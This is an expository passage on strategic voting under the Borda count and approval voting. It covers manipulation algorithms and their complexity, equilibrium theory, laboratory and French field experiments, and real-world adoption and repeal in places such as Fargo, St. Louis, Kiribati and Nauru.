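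When two groups of voters each insincerely rank the other's favourite last, the Borda count can elect an item that nobody ranks first. Suppose six voters prefer A over B over C over D and four prefer B over A over C over D. If all vote sincerely, A wins with 26 points to 24 for B, 10 for C and none for D. If two of B's supporters instead vote B over C over D over A, A's total falls to 22 and B wins. A's supporters can lower B's total in the same way. If all ten voters put their favourite first, C second and the rival last, the totals are 18 for A, 12 for B, 20 for C and 10 for D. C wins, although every voter prefers both A and B to C.

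With m items, C gets m − 2 points from each voter in such a contest, while A gets m − 1 points from each voter in its own camp and none from the other camp. C therefore wins unless one camp has at least (m − 2)/(m − 1) of the voters, which is two thirds with four items and eight ninths with ten. The camps could avoid electing C by spreading their second places over several weak items, but their voters would have to coordinate.

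### Finding the best Borda ballot

A single voter who knows the other ballots can quickly work out their own best ballot. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick described a greedy method for doing this under the Borda count. To test whether an item can win, the voter ranks it first and orders the rest from lowest to highest total on the other ballots, so that the strongest rival gets the fewest points. After testing every item, the voter casts the ballot that elects their favorite among those that can win.

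The method works because the voter has to give m − 2, m − 3, …, 0 points to the rivals in some order. If a ballot gives a stronger rival more points than a weaker one, swapping their points never raises the highest rival total. So if the target doesn't win with the greedy ballot, no other ballot can make it win.

Suppose that in a Borda count two voters rank B over C over A over D, a third ranks A over C over B over D, and a fourth ranks A over B over C over D. B wins with 9 points to A's 8 and C's 7. If the fourth voter only swaps B and C, the top three items tie with 8 points each. The greedy ballot puts A first and then ranks the others from fewest to most points on the other three ballots, where D has none, C has 6 and B has 7. This ballot, A over D over C over B, makes A win outright with 8 points to 7 each for B and C. To get this result, the fourth voter has to rank D second, although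 all four voters actually consider it the worst item.

Teplova and Ianovski prove in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* that, under any scoring rule, a voter can check whether any gain is possible by testing one ballot instead of testing each item. This ballot first lists the items the voter prefers to the current winner, from strongest to weakest, and then all the others, from weakest to strongest.

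Two cooperating voters face a harder problem, since each must choose a ballot that works with the other's. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) describes an election in which two honest ballots give A 3 points, B 4, C 5 and D none. Two manipulators want to elect D, and ties are broken in D's favor. If the first uses the greedy ballot, D over A over B over C, then A, B and C all have 5 points and D has 3. Even if the second also ranks D first, one rival gets two more points and beats D by 7 to 6.

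But D can win if the first voter ranks the items D, B, A, C and the second ranks them D, A, C, B. All four items then have 6 points. For D to win, A can gain at most 3 points from these two ballots, B at most 2 and C at most 1. These limits add up to 6, which is how many points the two ballots must give the three rivals, so each rival must gain exactly its limit.

Davies and colleagues use the same tightness to prove that the problem for two manipulators is NP-hard. If an algorithm could solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the election, a large class of famously difficult problems could also be solved in polynomial time. They start from a puzzle already known to be NP-hard: given k numbers that add up to k(k + 1), can we fill each of two rows with the numbers 1 to k, in any order, so that the columns add up to the given numbers? They build an election in which the rows are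 the two manipulators' ballots and the given numbers are the points that each rival can gain without beating the target. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, proved the result independently and showed that it holds even with three honest ballots. In 2020 *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* still listed the case of more than two manipulators as open.

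This hardness offers little protection, because it concerns the worst cases. Betzler and colleagues find that the elections in their proof are unlike realistic ones, because a large number of rivals must leave the manipulators no spare points. The difficulty also depends on having many items. For any fixed number of items, an algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows only polynomially with the number of voters.

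Approximate methods work well even with many candidates. Manipulators who fill in their ballots greedily, one at a time, need at most one more ballot than the minimum. Davies and colleagues tested a method that plans all the ballots together. It gives the rival with the most room for points per remaining ballot the largest score that still fits. In 32,502 random elections with 4 to 128 candidates, this method found the smallest group of manipulators in 99 percent of elections, compared with 75 percent for the one-at-a-time method. It did equally well when voters' rankings were correlated.

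Lack of information is probably a greater obstacle than lack of computing power. All these methods assume that manipulators know every item's total from the other ballots. Members of a small committee may be able to guess these totals, but voters in a public election usually have only polls.

### Which approval ballots are worth casting

Under approval voting, some ballots are never worth casting. Suppose that the group breaks ties by a fair lottery and that voters care only about who wins. Take any ballot that leaves out the voter's favourite, x, and add x to it. Only x's total changes, and it rises by one point. There are four cases:

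- If x was already the only winner, it still is.
- If x was tied for first place, it now wins alone.
- If x was one point behind, it joins the tied winners, which can only improve the lottery for this voter.
- If x was further behind, nothing changes.

Adding the favourite therefore never hurts, and by the same reasoning, neither does leaving out the item the voter likes least. If that item was tied for first place, it drops out of the lottery. If it was winning alone, it either keeps winning or shares first place with items that were one point behind. So whatever the other ballots are, some best reply includes the favourite and leaves out the least-liked item.

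With three strictly ranked items, this leaves two ballots to consider, the favourite alone and the top two. Both are sincere. With four items, a voter who ranks A over B over C over D also has to consider approving A and C but not B. Laslier and Sanver (2010), in *The Basic Approval Voting Game*, prove that a voter who knows the other ballots never needs to skip an item in this way. Call the items with the most approvals from the other voters the front-runners. The voter has two options:

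- They can elect their favourite front-runner by approving it and everything they like better.
- They can approve no front-runner and instead bring items that are one point behind into the tie. They then do best to approve everything they like better than the average of the resulting lottery.

Both ballots are sincere, and one of them is always a best reply.

A voter who is unsure about the other ballots may have a reason to skip an item while approving one they like less. Laslier and Sanver give an example from *Approval Voting: Three Examples* (De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier, 2005). One voter has utilities of 1000 for A, 867 for B, 866 for C and 0 for D. A second voter is certain to approve B and approves A with probability 3/4. A third is certain to approve D and approves C with probability 3/4. The first voter's best ballot is A and C, with an expected utility of 917.4, compared with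 917.0 for A alone and 916.9 for A and B. Approving B or C gives nearly the same protection against D, but approving B would more often create a tie with A. The voter gains very little by skipping B, and only because B and C are almost equally good.

### Why two-level preferences remove the problem

If a voter's preferences are dichotomous, all the good items are favourites and all the bad ones are worst items, so the argument about adding and dropping items covers every item. Any ballot can be turned into the one that names exactly the good items by adding the missing good items one at a time and then dropping the bad ones one at a time. No step lowers the probability that a good item wins, so the final ballot is at least as good as the original, whatever the other voters do. Approval voting is therefore strategyproof when preferences are dichotomous.

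The Borda count is not strategyproof even for these voters. Suppose it allows tied rankings and gives tied items the average of the points for their positions. A voter who likes A and B equally and dislikes C can tie A with B, which puts A 1.5 points ahead of C. Ranking A over B over C puts A 2 points ahead. If A and C are close and B has no chance of winning, the voter gains by ranking A over B despite liking them equally.

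### Choosing a cutoff from the likely ties

With three or more levels of preference, the best cutoff depends on which ties are likely. Weber describes a voter's beliefs by a probability p(x, y) for each pair of items, the chance that one more point of difference between x and y would decide which of them wins. Let u(x) be the voter's utility if x wins, and v(x) the points that their ballot gives to x. If we ignore ties between three or more items, the expected gain from the ballot is the sum over all pairs of

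p(x, y) × (v(x) − v(y)) × (u(x) − u(y))

Collecting the terms with v(x) gives each item a rating:

G(x) = sum over other items y of p(x, y) × (u(x) − u(y))

The expected gain is the sum of v(x) × G(x) over all items. An approval voter can set each v(x) to 0 or 1 separately, so they maximize this gain by approving exactly the items with a positive rating G(x). If all ties are equally likely, these are the better-than-average items, which matches the rule from the earlier discussion of moving cutoffs.

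For a voter with utilities of 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, B's rating is 6p(B, C) − 4p(A, B). The voter should approve B if a tie between B and C is more than two thirds as likely as a tie between A and B. Whether to approve B therefore depends on how much the voter likes B, as well as on how the voter ranks the candidates.

The same ratings explain why a Borda voter might bury a strong rival, ranking it below items they like less. The voter has to assign the points m − 1, m − 2, …, 0, so they should rank the items from highest G to lowest. If the only likely tie is between A and B, a voter who prefers A gives A a positive rating, B a negative one, and every other item a rating near zero, so their best ballot puts A first and B last.

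*A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) defines a voting equilibrium as a situation in which voters act on their preferences and their beliefs about which items are in contention, and the result confirms those beliefs. Under plurality, the belief that only A and B can win is self-fulfilling, because nobody wants to waste a vote on C. Under the Borda count with three items, the same belief is self-defeating. Everyone ranks one of A and B first and the other last, so C gets one point from every voter. The weaker of A and B averages at most one point per voter, so C ties with it or beats it.

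### The leader rule

Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, derives a simple rule for approval voters from the assumption that each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. In a large electorate with no expected ties, some ties for first place are then far more likely than others. Suppose that voters expect A to finish first, B second and C third. C can tie with B for first place only if A falls below both of them, whereas a tie between C and A requires only B to finish below them. As the electorate grows, C's tie with A becomes overwhelmingly more likely than its tie with B. In general, the most likely tie for any trailing item is with the leader, and the most likely tie for the leader is with the runner-up.

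Only the most likely tie affects the sign of an item's rating, so the voter should:

- approve every item they like better than the expected leader
- approve no item they like less than the leader
- approve the leader if they like it better than the expected runner-up

Laslier (2009) named this behaviour in *The Leader rule*. It always produces a sincere ballot, and voters need to predict only which items will finish first and second.

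Suppose polls of a large electorate with the proportions of Profile 2 put B first and A second. Voters who rank A over B over C approve only A, those who rank B over C over A approve only B, and those who rank C over B over A approve both C and B. For every nine voters, B gets 5 approvals, A gets 4 and C gets 2, which matches the polls. If the polls had put A first and B second, the five in nine voters who rank A last would have approved both B and C. B and C would then have had 5 approvals each to A's 4, contrary to the polls.

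In an equilibrium without ties, only a Condorcet winner can win. The score of each item other than the leader is the number of voters who prefer it to the leader. Every voter approves exactly one of the leader and the runner-up, so their scores add up to n. The runner-up therefore scores less than n/2, and every other item scores even lower. So fewer than half the voters prefer any given item to the leader, which makes the leader the Condorcet winner. Conversely, if there is a Condorcet winner with a unique strongest challenger, there is exactly one equilibrium, and the Condorcet winner wins. If there is no Condorcet winner, any predicted winner loses to an item that a majority prefers, so no equilibrium without ties exists.

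Polls don't always lead voters to the equilibrium. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) simulates voters who all respond to each poll at once, using a modified leader rule. The results sometimes cycle or settle without electing the Condorcet winner. In one example, the Condorcet winner eventually wins from only 3 of 30 starting points.

The result also depends on having a large electorate. Laslier and Sanver give an equilibrium with three voters and four items in which the Condorcet winner gets no approvals:

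| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

D beats every other item by 2 to 1. But A, B and C tie if each voter approves only their favourite, and the lottery then gives each voter an expected utility of 11/3, which is more than the 3 they would get from D. Any voter who changed their ballot alone would do worse. A result that no single voter can improve on may still be open to change by a group. Brams and Sanver showed that, if voters use sincere ballots and always approve their favourite but never their worst item, a result is safe from every group of defectors only if the winner loses no head-to-head comparison.

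### A majority favourite that loses

The leader rule assumes that errors affect each item's score independently. In *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting* (2010), Matías Núñez instead studied uncertainty about how many people vote, with turnout following a Poisson distribution. He found an equilibrium in which a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first loses.

Conditions derived by Durand, Macé and Núñez (2019), in *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games*, make it easy to construct such a case. Suppose the expected electorate consists of:

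- 51 percent who rank C over A over B and approve C and A
- 39 percent who rank B over A over C and approve only B
- 10 percent who rank A over B over C and approve only A

A wins with 61 percent approval, C gets 51 percent and B gets 39 percent. C's supporters still approve A because, if their ballots affect the result, they will almost certainly decide between A and B rather than between A and C. Everyone who approves C also approves A, so A's lead over C is the number of voters who approve only A. With 1,000 expected voters, A and C tie only if none of the 100 expected voters in this group turns out, which has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. A tie between A and B has a probability of about e⁻²⁹, which is also tiny but far larger.

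The reasoning is correct for each voter individually, but C loses because all of C's supporters follow it. If about a fifth of them approved only C, C would tie with A. Under the leader rule, none of them would approve A, because they prefer C, the runner-up, to A, the leader. Durand and colleagues show that, with three candidates and random turnout, every stable equilibrium violates the ordering of ties that the leader rule depends on.

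Such failures seem to be rare, though. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, prove that with three candidates and random turnout, a Condorcet winner always wins in at least one equilibrium. They also searched 10,000 random preference profiles for bad equilibria of the kind above, in which only voters' rankings matter, and found them in 0.1 percent of the profiles with a Condorcet winner. In their simulated campaigns, where some voters revise their ballots after each poll, the Condorcet winner won 99.96 percent of the time under approval voting and 66.1 percent under plurality. The simulations start from random polls, treat all mixtures of rankings as equally likely, and do not include the Borda count.

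### Two similar items against a third

A majority can also fail to coordinate because voters are competing within it. Suppose twelve voters choose between two similar items, A and B, and a third item, C:

- 4 voters rank A over B over C
- 3 voters rank B over A over C
- 5 voters rank C over A over B and approve only C

Seven of the twelve rank C last. Their choice is whether to approve both A and B or only their favourite:

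| | B's supporters approve both | B's supporters approve only B |
|---|---|---|
| A's supporters approve both | A 7, B 7, C 5: A and B tie | A 4, B 7, C 5: B wins |
| A's supporters approve only A | A 7, B 3, C 5: A wins | A 4, B 3, C 5: C wins |

Each camp gains by withholding approval from the other's favourite if the other camp doesn't do the same, but if both withhold it, both get their worst result. Suppose the seven voters have utilities of 10 for their favourite, 8 for the similar item and 0 for C. A supporter of A then gives B a rating of 8p(B, C) − 2p(A, B), so they withhold approval from B if a tie between A and B seems more than four times as likely as one between B and C. When C looks weak, both camps may withhold approval for this reason, and C then wins.

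C's victory isn't an equilibrium. If just one of B's supporters also approved A, A would tie with C, and with two it would win. A good poll can therefore prevent the accident. Once voters expect A to lead and C to come second, the leader rule tells B's supporters to approve A as well, while A's supporters approve only A. A then wins with 7 approvals to C's 5 and B's 3. Agreement is hardest when A and B look equally strong, because it is then unclear which camp should give way. (Similar items on the ballot may also be the result of strategic nomination.)

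The outcome under approval voting depends on why the majority is divided. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) finds that if majority voters want the same thing but have different information about which candidate is better, approval voting has a single equilibrium, with the same outcome as if they had shared their information and coordinated. If some of them have conflicting preferences, this remains true only when the fraction of such voters isn't too large.

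The Borda count creates the same temptation, with a worse penalty. With honest rankings, A wins with 16 points to 10 each for B and C. If A's supporters rank B last and B's supporters rank A last, C wins with 17 points to A's 13 and B's 6. The penalty is worse because each voter who moves a similar item to last place gives C a point, while withholding approval from that item gives C nothing.

### Counting the profiles that voters can manipulate

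Researchers often compare rules by the share of profiles on which at least one voter can gain by changing their ballot. With three voters and three items there are 216 profiles, few enough for a complete count. If A wins ties against B and C, and B wins ties against C, the results are:

| Rule and honest ballots | Profiles where a voter can gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, true rankings | 51 | 23.6% |
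| Approval voting, everyone approves one item | 36 | 16.7% |
| Approval voting, everyone approves two items | 99 | 45.8% |

Approval voting is thus either less or more manipulable than the Borda count, depending on which sincere ballots we take as the starting point. With three items, though, an approval voter always has a sincere ballot that is a best reply. If we count only insincere ballots as manipulation, no approval voter needs to manipulate on any of the 216 profiles. Supporters of approval voting will prefer this count, but critics can reply that a voter who moves their cutoff to suit the polls is still voting strategically, even if the ballot is sincere.

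Counts like these also treat every profile as equally likely, although real rankings have much in common. They assume that one voter knows all the other ballots and changes their own while nobody else reacts. With only three voters, the tie-breaking rule also greatly affects the count. With thousands of voters, a single ballot almost never changes the result, so a useful count has to cover groups, and its result then depends on how large a group can coordinate. The counts also treat large and trivial gains alike, and they leave out the losses of voters who misjudge the situation, such as the four who bury B in Profile 2.

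Teplova and Ianovski try to compare how manipulable voting rules are without assuming which profiles are likely. They call one rule more manipulable than another if voters can manipulate it on every profile where they can manipulate the other. They apply this test to the k-approval rules and to versions of the Borda count that give points only to the top k places. No two k-approval rules can be ranked this way, since each can be manipulated on some profiles where the other cannot. The same is true of the Borda versions, apart from some cases with only two voters. Teplova and Ianovski conclude that the test is poorly suited to voting rules. The test also leaves open how approval voting with free cutoffs compares with the Borda count.

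## How people vote under the two rules

Voters who want to gain from a dishonest ballot need to guess how others will vote and work out a good ballot in response. Researchers can't measure how often voters do this from ballots alone, because ballots don't reveal what voters really want. Laboratory experiments solve this problem by paying each participant according to which item wins, so the payments determine the preferences. Real elections have higher stakes, but researchers can only infer what the voters wanted.

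### A divided majority in the laboratory

Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, based their payments on the example Borda used against plurality. Groups of fourteen voters chose between three candidates named after colours:

| Number of voters | Payment if Orange wins | If Green wins | If Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
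| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Eight of the fourteen like Blue least, so Blue is the Condorcet loser. Under plurality, Blue still wins by 6 votes to 4 and 4 if everyone votes for their favourite. All participants saw the table. Each group voted eight times before the researchers reshuffled its members. For each rule, one set of 28 people voted without polls and another set answered a poll before every election, which made 288 elections in all. Counting ties as fractions of a win, Blue won this often:

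| Rule | Without polls | With polls |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26.0% | 19.8% |
| Approval voting | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Borda count | 9.7% | 11.1% |

With only two sets of people per rule, the difference between plurality and the other two rules is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064).

Blue remained a threat in approval elections because fewer than half of the majority's ballots approved both Orange and Green. The eight majority voters could approve both or only their favourite. If half of each camp approved both, all three candidates tied at 6 votes. Without polls, 46 percent of the majority's ballots named both and 41 percent named only the favourite. With polls, the figures were 37 and 57 percent. Majority voters approved both more often when Blue had led the previous poll or election, as the theory of cutoffs predicts.

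Under the Borda count, honest ballots give Orange and Green 15 points each and Blue 12, if Blue's supporters split their second places evenly. If one voter from each majority camp buries the other camp's favourite by ranking it last, all three candidates tie with 14. Majority voters did this on 19 percent of their ballots without polls and 14 percent with them, which is between one and two voters in each group of eight and enough to make the race close. They buried more often when Blue had trailed in the previous count and burying looked safe. Most majority voters, 72 percent without polls and 76 percent with them, ranked the candidates honestly.

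Participants also tried to manipulate the polls. Before Borda elections, Blue's supporters left more than two thirds of their poll forms blank, apparently to make Blue look harmless. In the 42 Borda elections where the poll had a single leader, that candidate won or tied only 18 times. Under approval voting, the poll leader won outright in 23 of 43 elections. Plurality polls were much more accurate, because they showed the majority which candidate to unite behind. The leader rule assumes that voters can predict the top two candidates, which is difficult if people answer polls strategically.

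Orange and Green are equally good for the majority as a whole, so this experiment could not test whether groups find the best compromise. Granic (2016), in *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, added an item that everyone ranks second. The 336 participants voted in groups of seven:

- 2 voters rank A over D over C over B
- 3 voters rank B over D over C over A
- 2 voters rank C over D over A over B

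D is the Condorcet winner, although nobody ranks it first. B is the Condorcet loser but wins under plurality if everyone votes for their favourite. Half of the participants knew the whole group's preferences, and the other half knew only their own preferences and the results of past elections.

| Rule | D wins, voters informed | D wins, voters uninformed | B wins, voters informed | B wins, voters uninformed |
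|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 75% | 62% | 17% | 24% |
| Borda count | 73% | 72% | 7% | 9% |
| Plurality | 54% | 9% | 35% | 47% |

Uninformed plurality voters had little chance to discover D, because honest voters give it no votes in the first election. Honest Borda ballots give D 14 points, C 11, B 9 and A 8. Under approval voting, D's total depends on how many voters approve their second choice.

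D was easy to approve because it paid everyone about 80 units, compared with about 100 for their favourite and 60 for their third choice. If second choices had been worth much less, fewer people would probably have approved D, but honest Borda ballots would still have elected it. *Voting for Compromises* reports three experiments with 5,820 participants in which approval voting and the Borda count also favoured equal or efficient outcomes, whereas plurality could lead groups to choose selfish ones. Approval voting and the Borda count differed when the efficient option benefited a majority at the expense of equality.

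### How often Borda voters manipulate

Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, gave one voter in a committee of three the chance to change the result alone. This voter ranks the options A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D and C, B, A, D. If everyone votes honestly, B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 5. By voting A, D, C, B, the first voter can make A win with 6 points to 5 each for B and C. To this voter, a win was worth 14 units for A, 9 for B, 3 for C and nothing for D.

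When first voters knew the others' preferences but not their ballots, only 11 or 17 percent, depending on the payments, cast a ballot that would have elected A if the others voted honestly. When first voters saw the others' ballots, 50 or 52 percent of those who could improve the result did so.

Most of the others who knew only the preferences voted strategically. Almost half of the voters with this information moved B to the top of their ballots, although they preferred A. If the others vote honestly, this raises B's lead to 3 points. The ballot that elects A puts A only one point ahead, so an unexpected ranking from another voter could elect C instead. Most participants who moved B up said they wanted to avoid a bad result. Kube and Puppe call this satisficing, or securing an acceptable outcome instead of trying for the best one.

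Kube and Puppe regard the rate of about 50 percent as an upper bound for elections outside the laboratory, which are more complex. That may be true for voters acting alone, but perhaps not for organized groups. Participants in the experiment played three rounds and learned the results only at the end, whereas a party can work out a good ballot once and tell all its members how to vote.

Dishonest ballots are not always strategic. About a quarter of the voters who knew nothing about the others' preferences still misreported their own, and a follow-up with 96 new participants found a similar rate among voters in the same two roles. Answers to a questionnaire suggest that some people who had come to take part in an experiment found it hard just to report their assigned preferences. Other experiments may therefore also overstate how often people vote strategically.

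*Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compares plurality, approval voting and the Borda count using a model in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about others. Borda voters departed from honest ballots most often but did not find the best replies. Plurality voters most often voted honestly and most often found the best reply, with approval voters in between. The best reply under the Borda count can be hard to find. In Kube and Puppe's example, it puts everyone's least favourite item second. Approval voters have an easier calculation. In the experiments in *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules*, rational choice theory predicted approval ballots very well when preferences followed positions on a line.

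Forsythe and colleagues, by contrast, found less honest voting under plurality than under the Borda count. Among their majority voters, 60 to 62 percent of plurality ballots went to the voter's favourite, compared with 72 to 76 percent honest Borda ballots. The majority had a strong reason to abandon one of its favourites under plurality, because splitting its vote would elect Blue. How honestly people vote therefore depends on the group's preferences as well as the rule.

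### Approval ballots at French presidential elections

France elects its president in two rounds. Voters choose one candidate in the first, and if nobody gets a majority, the top two go to a run-off. During the first round in April 2002, researchers set up experimental polling stations next to official ones and invited people who had just voted to fill in an approval ballot listing the same sixteen candidates. Baujard and Igersheim (2010), in *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting*, describe this experiment and the one they ran in 2007, when they also asked voters to grade each candidate 0, 1 or 2. Later experiments followed the same plan.

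More than three quarters of the voters at the 2002 polling stations took part, and they approved about three candidates each. In 2007, with twelve candidates, voters approved a little over two on average. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2022) reports that 2,340 of the roughly 5,000 voters invited in three cities took part in 2012. The 2017 experiment collected 3,853 ballots at 13 polling stations in four cities.

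The approval results differed from the official ones in a consistent way. In 2002 Jacques Chirac and the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen reached the run-off. Laslier and Vander Straeten (2003), in *Approval Voting: An Experiment during the French 2002 Presidential Election*, found that these two were better than the others at turning approvals into official votes. The centrist François Bayrou came fourth officially, but Granic notes that his approval was comparable to Le Pen's. In 2007 Bayrou came third officially but got the most approvals at the experimental stations. Baujard and colleagues conclude from the 2012 results that the official system favours "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings, while approval voting and grading favour "inclusive" ones, who have support across much of the electorate.

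The official system also gives voters a reason to abandon candidates who seem unlikely to reach the run-off. In 2017 the Socialist Benoît Hamon fell steadily in the polls and finished with 6.4 percent. Baujard and Lebon (2020), in *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, argue that such a score does not prove that voters rejected a candidate. According to their approval data, voters wanted change but did not reject the established parties.

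These experiments are better evidence of voters' opinions than of how they would vote strategically. The approval ballots had no effect on who became president, so voters had no reason to withhold approval from a rival of their favourite. The participants were volunteers from a few places, and the candidates had campaigned for an election in which each voter could choose only one of them. A binding approval election might attract other candidates and encourage all candidates to seek approval from voters who prefer someone else.

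Approval ballots also don't show whether the winner would have won a Borda count or beaten every rival head to head. In 1998 Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman used a statistical model to estimate the rankings behind approval ballots from seven real elections, and found that the approval, Borda and Condorcet winners mostly coincided. But they assumed that the number of candidates a voter approves is unrelated to the voter's ranking. This assumption excludes many of the cases in which approval and Borda results differ sharply, so it may partly explain the agreement.

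### Ballots that name one candidate

The Mathematical Association of America elected its president by approval voting in 1987. Of the 3,924 voters, 79 percent approved only one of the five candidates, 16 percent approved two, and nearly all the rest approved three. The winner had approval from 1,267 people, or 32 percent of voters. Dartmouth College students elected their student body president by approval voting from 2011 to 2016. In 2014 and 2016 more than 80 percent of voters chose a single candidate, and the winners had less than 40 percent.

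Critics see such results as a failure of the rule. They argue that if nearly everyone names only one candidate, approval voting becomes almost the same as plurality voting, and a winner approved by a third of the voters has not been shown to be broadly acceptable. Supporters answer that voters were free to name more candidates, so those who named only one may have found only that candidate acceptable or may not have known the others.

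A voter who names only one candidate doesn't necessarily dislike all the others. In a laboratory experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, majority voters would earn $1.60 if their favourite won, $1.20 if their second choice won and $0.30 if their third choice won, yet about half of their ballots named only the favourite.

Single-name ballots also don't always waste influence. If a voter's favourite is one of the two front-runners, leaving out the other may be the best choice. But a voter who approves only a trailing candidate has no say between the front-runners. In 1987, about 3,100 ballots named one candidate. The winner had 1,267 approvals, so the top two candidates together had at most 2,534, and more than 500 voters must have approved only a candidate outside the top two. They may have been indifferent between the top two, or they may not have known who was ahead, since a scientific society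 rarely has polls. Asking the same voters to rate every candidate would help distinguish the two explanations.

The number of approvals per ballot varies considerably between elections:

| Election | Candidates | Approvals per ballot |
|---|---|---|
| French experiment, 2002 | 16 | about 3 |
| Mathematical Association of America, 1987 | 5 | 1.3 |
| St. Louis mayoral primary, 2021 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 7 | 1.6 |
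| Fargo city commission, 2022 (two seats) | 15 | 3.1 |

Voters tend to approve more candidates when the list is longer. They approved about a fifth of the candidates in the French experiment and two fifths in St. Louis, so the figures don't support the idea that voters simply approve more freely in experiments than in real elections.

### Why organizations and cities dropped approval voting

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) used approval voting from 1987 to 2002. Its leaders adopted the rule when they feared that a candidate nominated by petition could win if the official nominees split the vote. They later dropped it on the grounds that few members approved more than one candidate and that the organization no longer needed it. The threat that had prompted the change had ended, so the repeal does not reflect low use alone.

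Dartmouth's alumni used approval voting to elect trustees to the college's board. In 2009 they voted by 82 to 18 percent to replace it with run-off elections. Petition candidates had recently won several seats against official nominees, and alumni were divided over who should control the board. The result therefore doesn't show whether alumni disliked approval voting itself or the candidates who had won under it.

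Fargo, North Dakota, was the first American city to adopt approval voting. In 2015, a candidate won a city commission seat with 22 percent of the vote in a six-way race. Voters approved the change with 63 percent of the vote in 2018, and the city first used the rule in June 2020. Two years later, the mayor won re-election with an estimated 65 percent approval. State legislators passed a ban in 2023, but Governor Doug Burgum vetoed it in defence of local control. In April 2025 his successor, Kelly Armstrong, signed a ban on both approval voting and ranked-choice voting, which ended Fargo's use of the rule. Because the state imposed the repeal, it is weak evidence of whether Fargo's voters were satisfied.

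St. Louis voters adopted a version of approval voting in November 2020. Voters can approve any number of candidates in a non-partisan primary, and the top two advance to a general election. In the first mayoral primary, in March 2021, Tishaura Jones had 57 percent approval, Cara Spencer 46, Lewis Reed 39 and Andrew Jones 14. Tishaura Jones won the general election. In the 2025 primary, Spencer had 68 percent approval and Tishaura Jones 33, and Spencer won the general election. Missouri amended its constitution in November 2024 to ban most voting methods of this kind, but the amendment exempts St. Louis.

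St. Louis is an imperfect test of ordinary approval voting because it has a second round. Supporters of a strong favourite can approve another candidate at less risk, since both can advance. They might also approve a weak opponent whom their favourite would beat in the general election, which has no purpose when the approval count decides the winner.

### The Borda count in use

Members of the French Academy knew one another and voted together repeatedly, which made it easier to learn how to manipulate the count. They often shortened their lists, exploiting the rule that gave unranked candidates zero points. Borda is said to have replied that he had intended his method only for honest people.

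In Slovenia, the Italian and Hungarian minorities each elect one member of the National Assembly by the Borda count. Only about 42 percent of voters rank a second candidate. When two candidates stand, a voter who names one has given a full ranking, and the Borda count is the same as majority rule. With three or more, the result is close to plurality when many voters name only one candidate. These small electorates have used the rule for a long time, which shows that it is workable, but not how it would perform in a national contest with many candidates and organized parties.

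Kiribati used the Borda count from 1979 to 2002 to decide who could run for president. Members of parliament ranked four of the nominees, and those with the most points went on to a popular vote. The political scientist Benjamin Reilly describes how factions used their rankings in 1991 to keep popular opponents off the presidential ballot. Such tactics suit a small parliament because its members can estimate one another's votes and agree on their rankings. Kube and Puppe's participants could do neither when they knew only the others' preferences. The design of the parliamentary ballot also made the tactic stronger, because a member could give a rival no points by leaving them out of the four ranked places.

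Nauru elects its parliament with a variant called the Dowdall system, after Desmond Dowdall, the official who devised it. Voters rank all the candidates, who get 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Each constituency has several seats, which go to the candidates with the most points. This scoring rule has larger steps near the top, so burying a rival hurts them less than under the Borda count. With five candidates, moving a rival from second place to last takes away 0.3 points, or 37.5 percent of the gap between first and last place. Under the Borda count, it takes away 3 points out of 4, or 75 percent.

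Fractional points also limit the effect of buffer candidates, whom voters can rank between their favourite and a serious rival. Suppose two candidates, A and B, compete for one seat. B's supporters rank q buffer candidates between B and A, while A's supporters rank A first and B second. Each of B's supporters then gives B a lead of 1 − 1/(q + 2) points, and each of A's supporters gives A a lead of 1/2. With one buffer candidate, B needs more than 3/7 of the voters to win, compared with more than 1/3 under the Borda count. Even with an unlimited number of buffer candidates, B needs more than a third of the voters, whereas under the Borda count any share is enough if there are enough buffer candidates.

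Buffer candidates have nevertheless stood in Nauru, where constituencies are small and a candidate may need to persuade only a few friends or relatives to run. Nauru has kept its system, while Kiribati abandoned the Borda count. Nauru's fractional points may be harder to manipulate, or the difference may be due to the voters, since the public votes in Nauru and members of parliament voted in Kiribati.

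## Whether the scores measure welfare or merit

Nauru's fractions and the Borda points differ in how much a second place is worth. One way to decide what it should be worth is to treat an item's total score as an estimate of its welfare, the sum of all voters' utilities if that item wins. This assumes that utilities can be compared between people, which many economists doubt. Another way is to treat the ballots as evidence about which item is truly best.

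### Borda points as expected utilities

Suppose each voter's utilities for the m items are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. These m numbers cut the line from 0 to 1 into m + 1 pieces. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, explain why all the pieces have the same average length. Place m + 1 random points on a circle, and no arc between neighbours has any reason to be longer than another. Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives the line. Each piece therefore has an average length of 1/(m + 1), and the item in position r has m + 1 − r pieces below it:

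expected utility of the item in position r = (m + 1 − r)/(m + 1)

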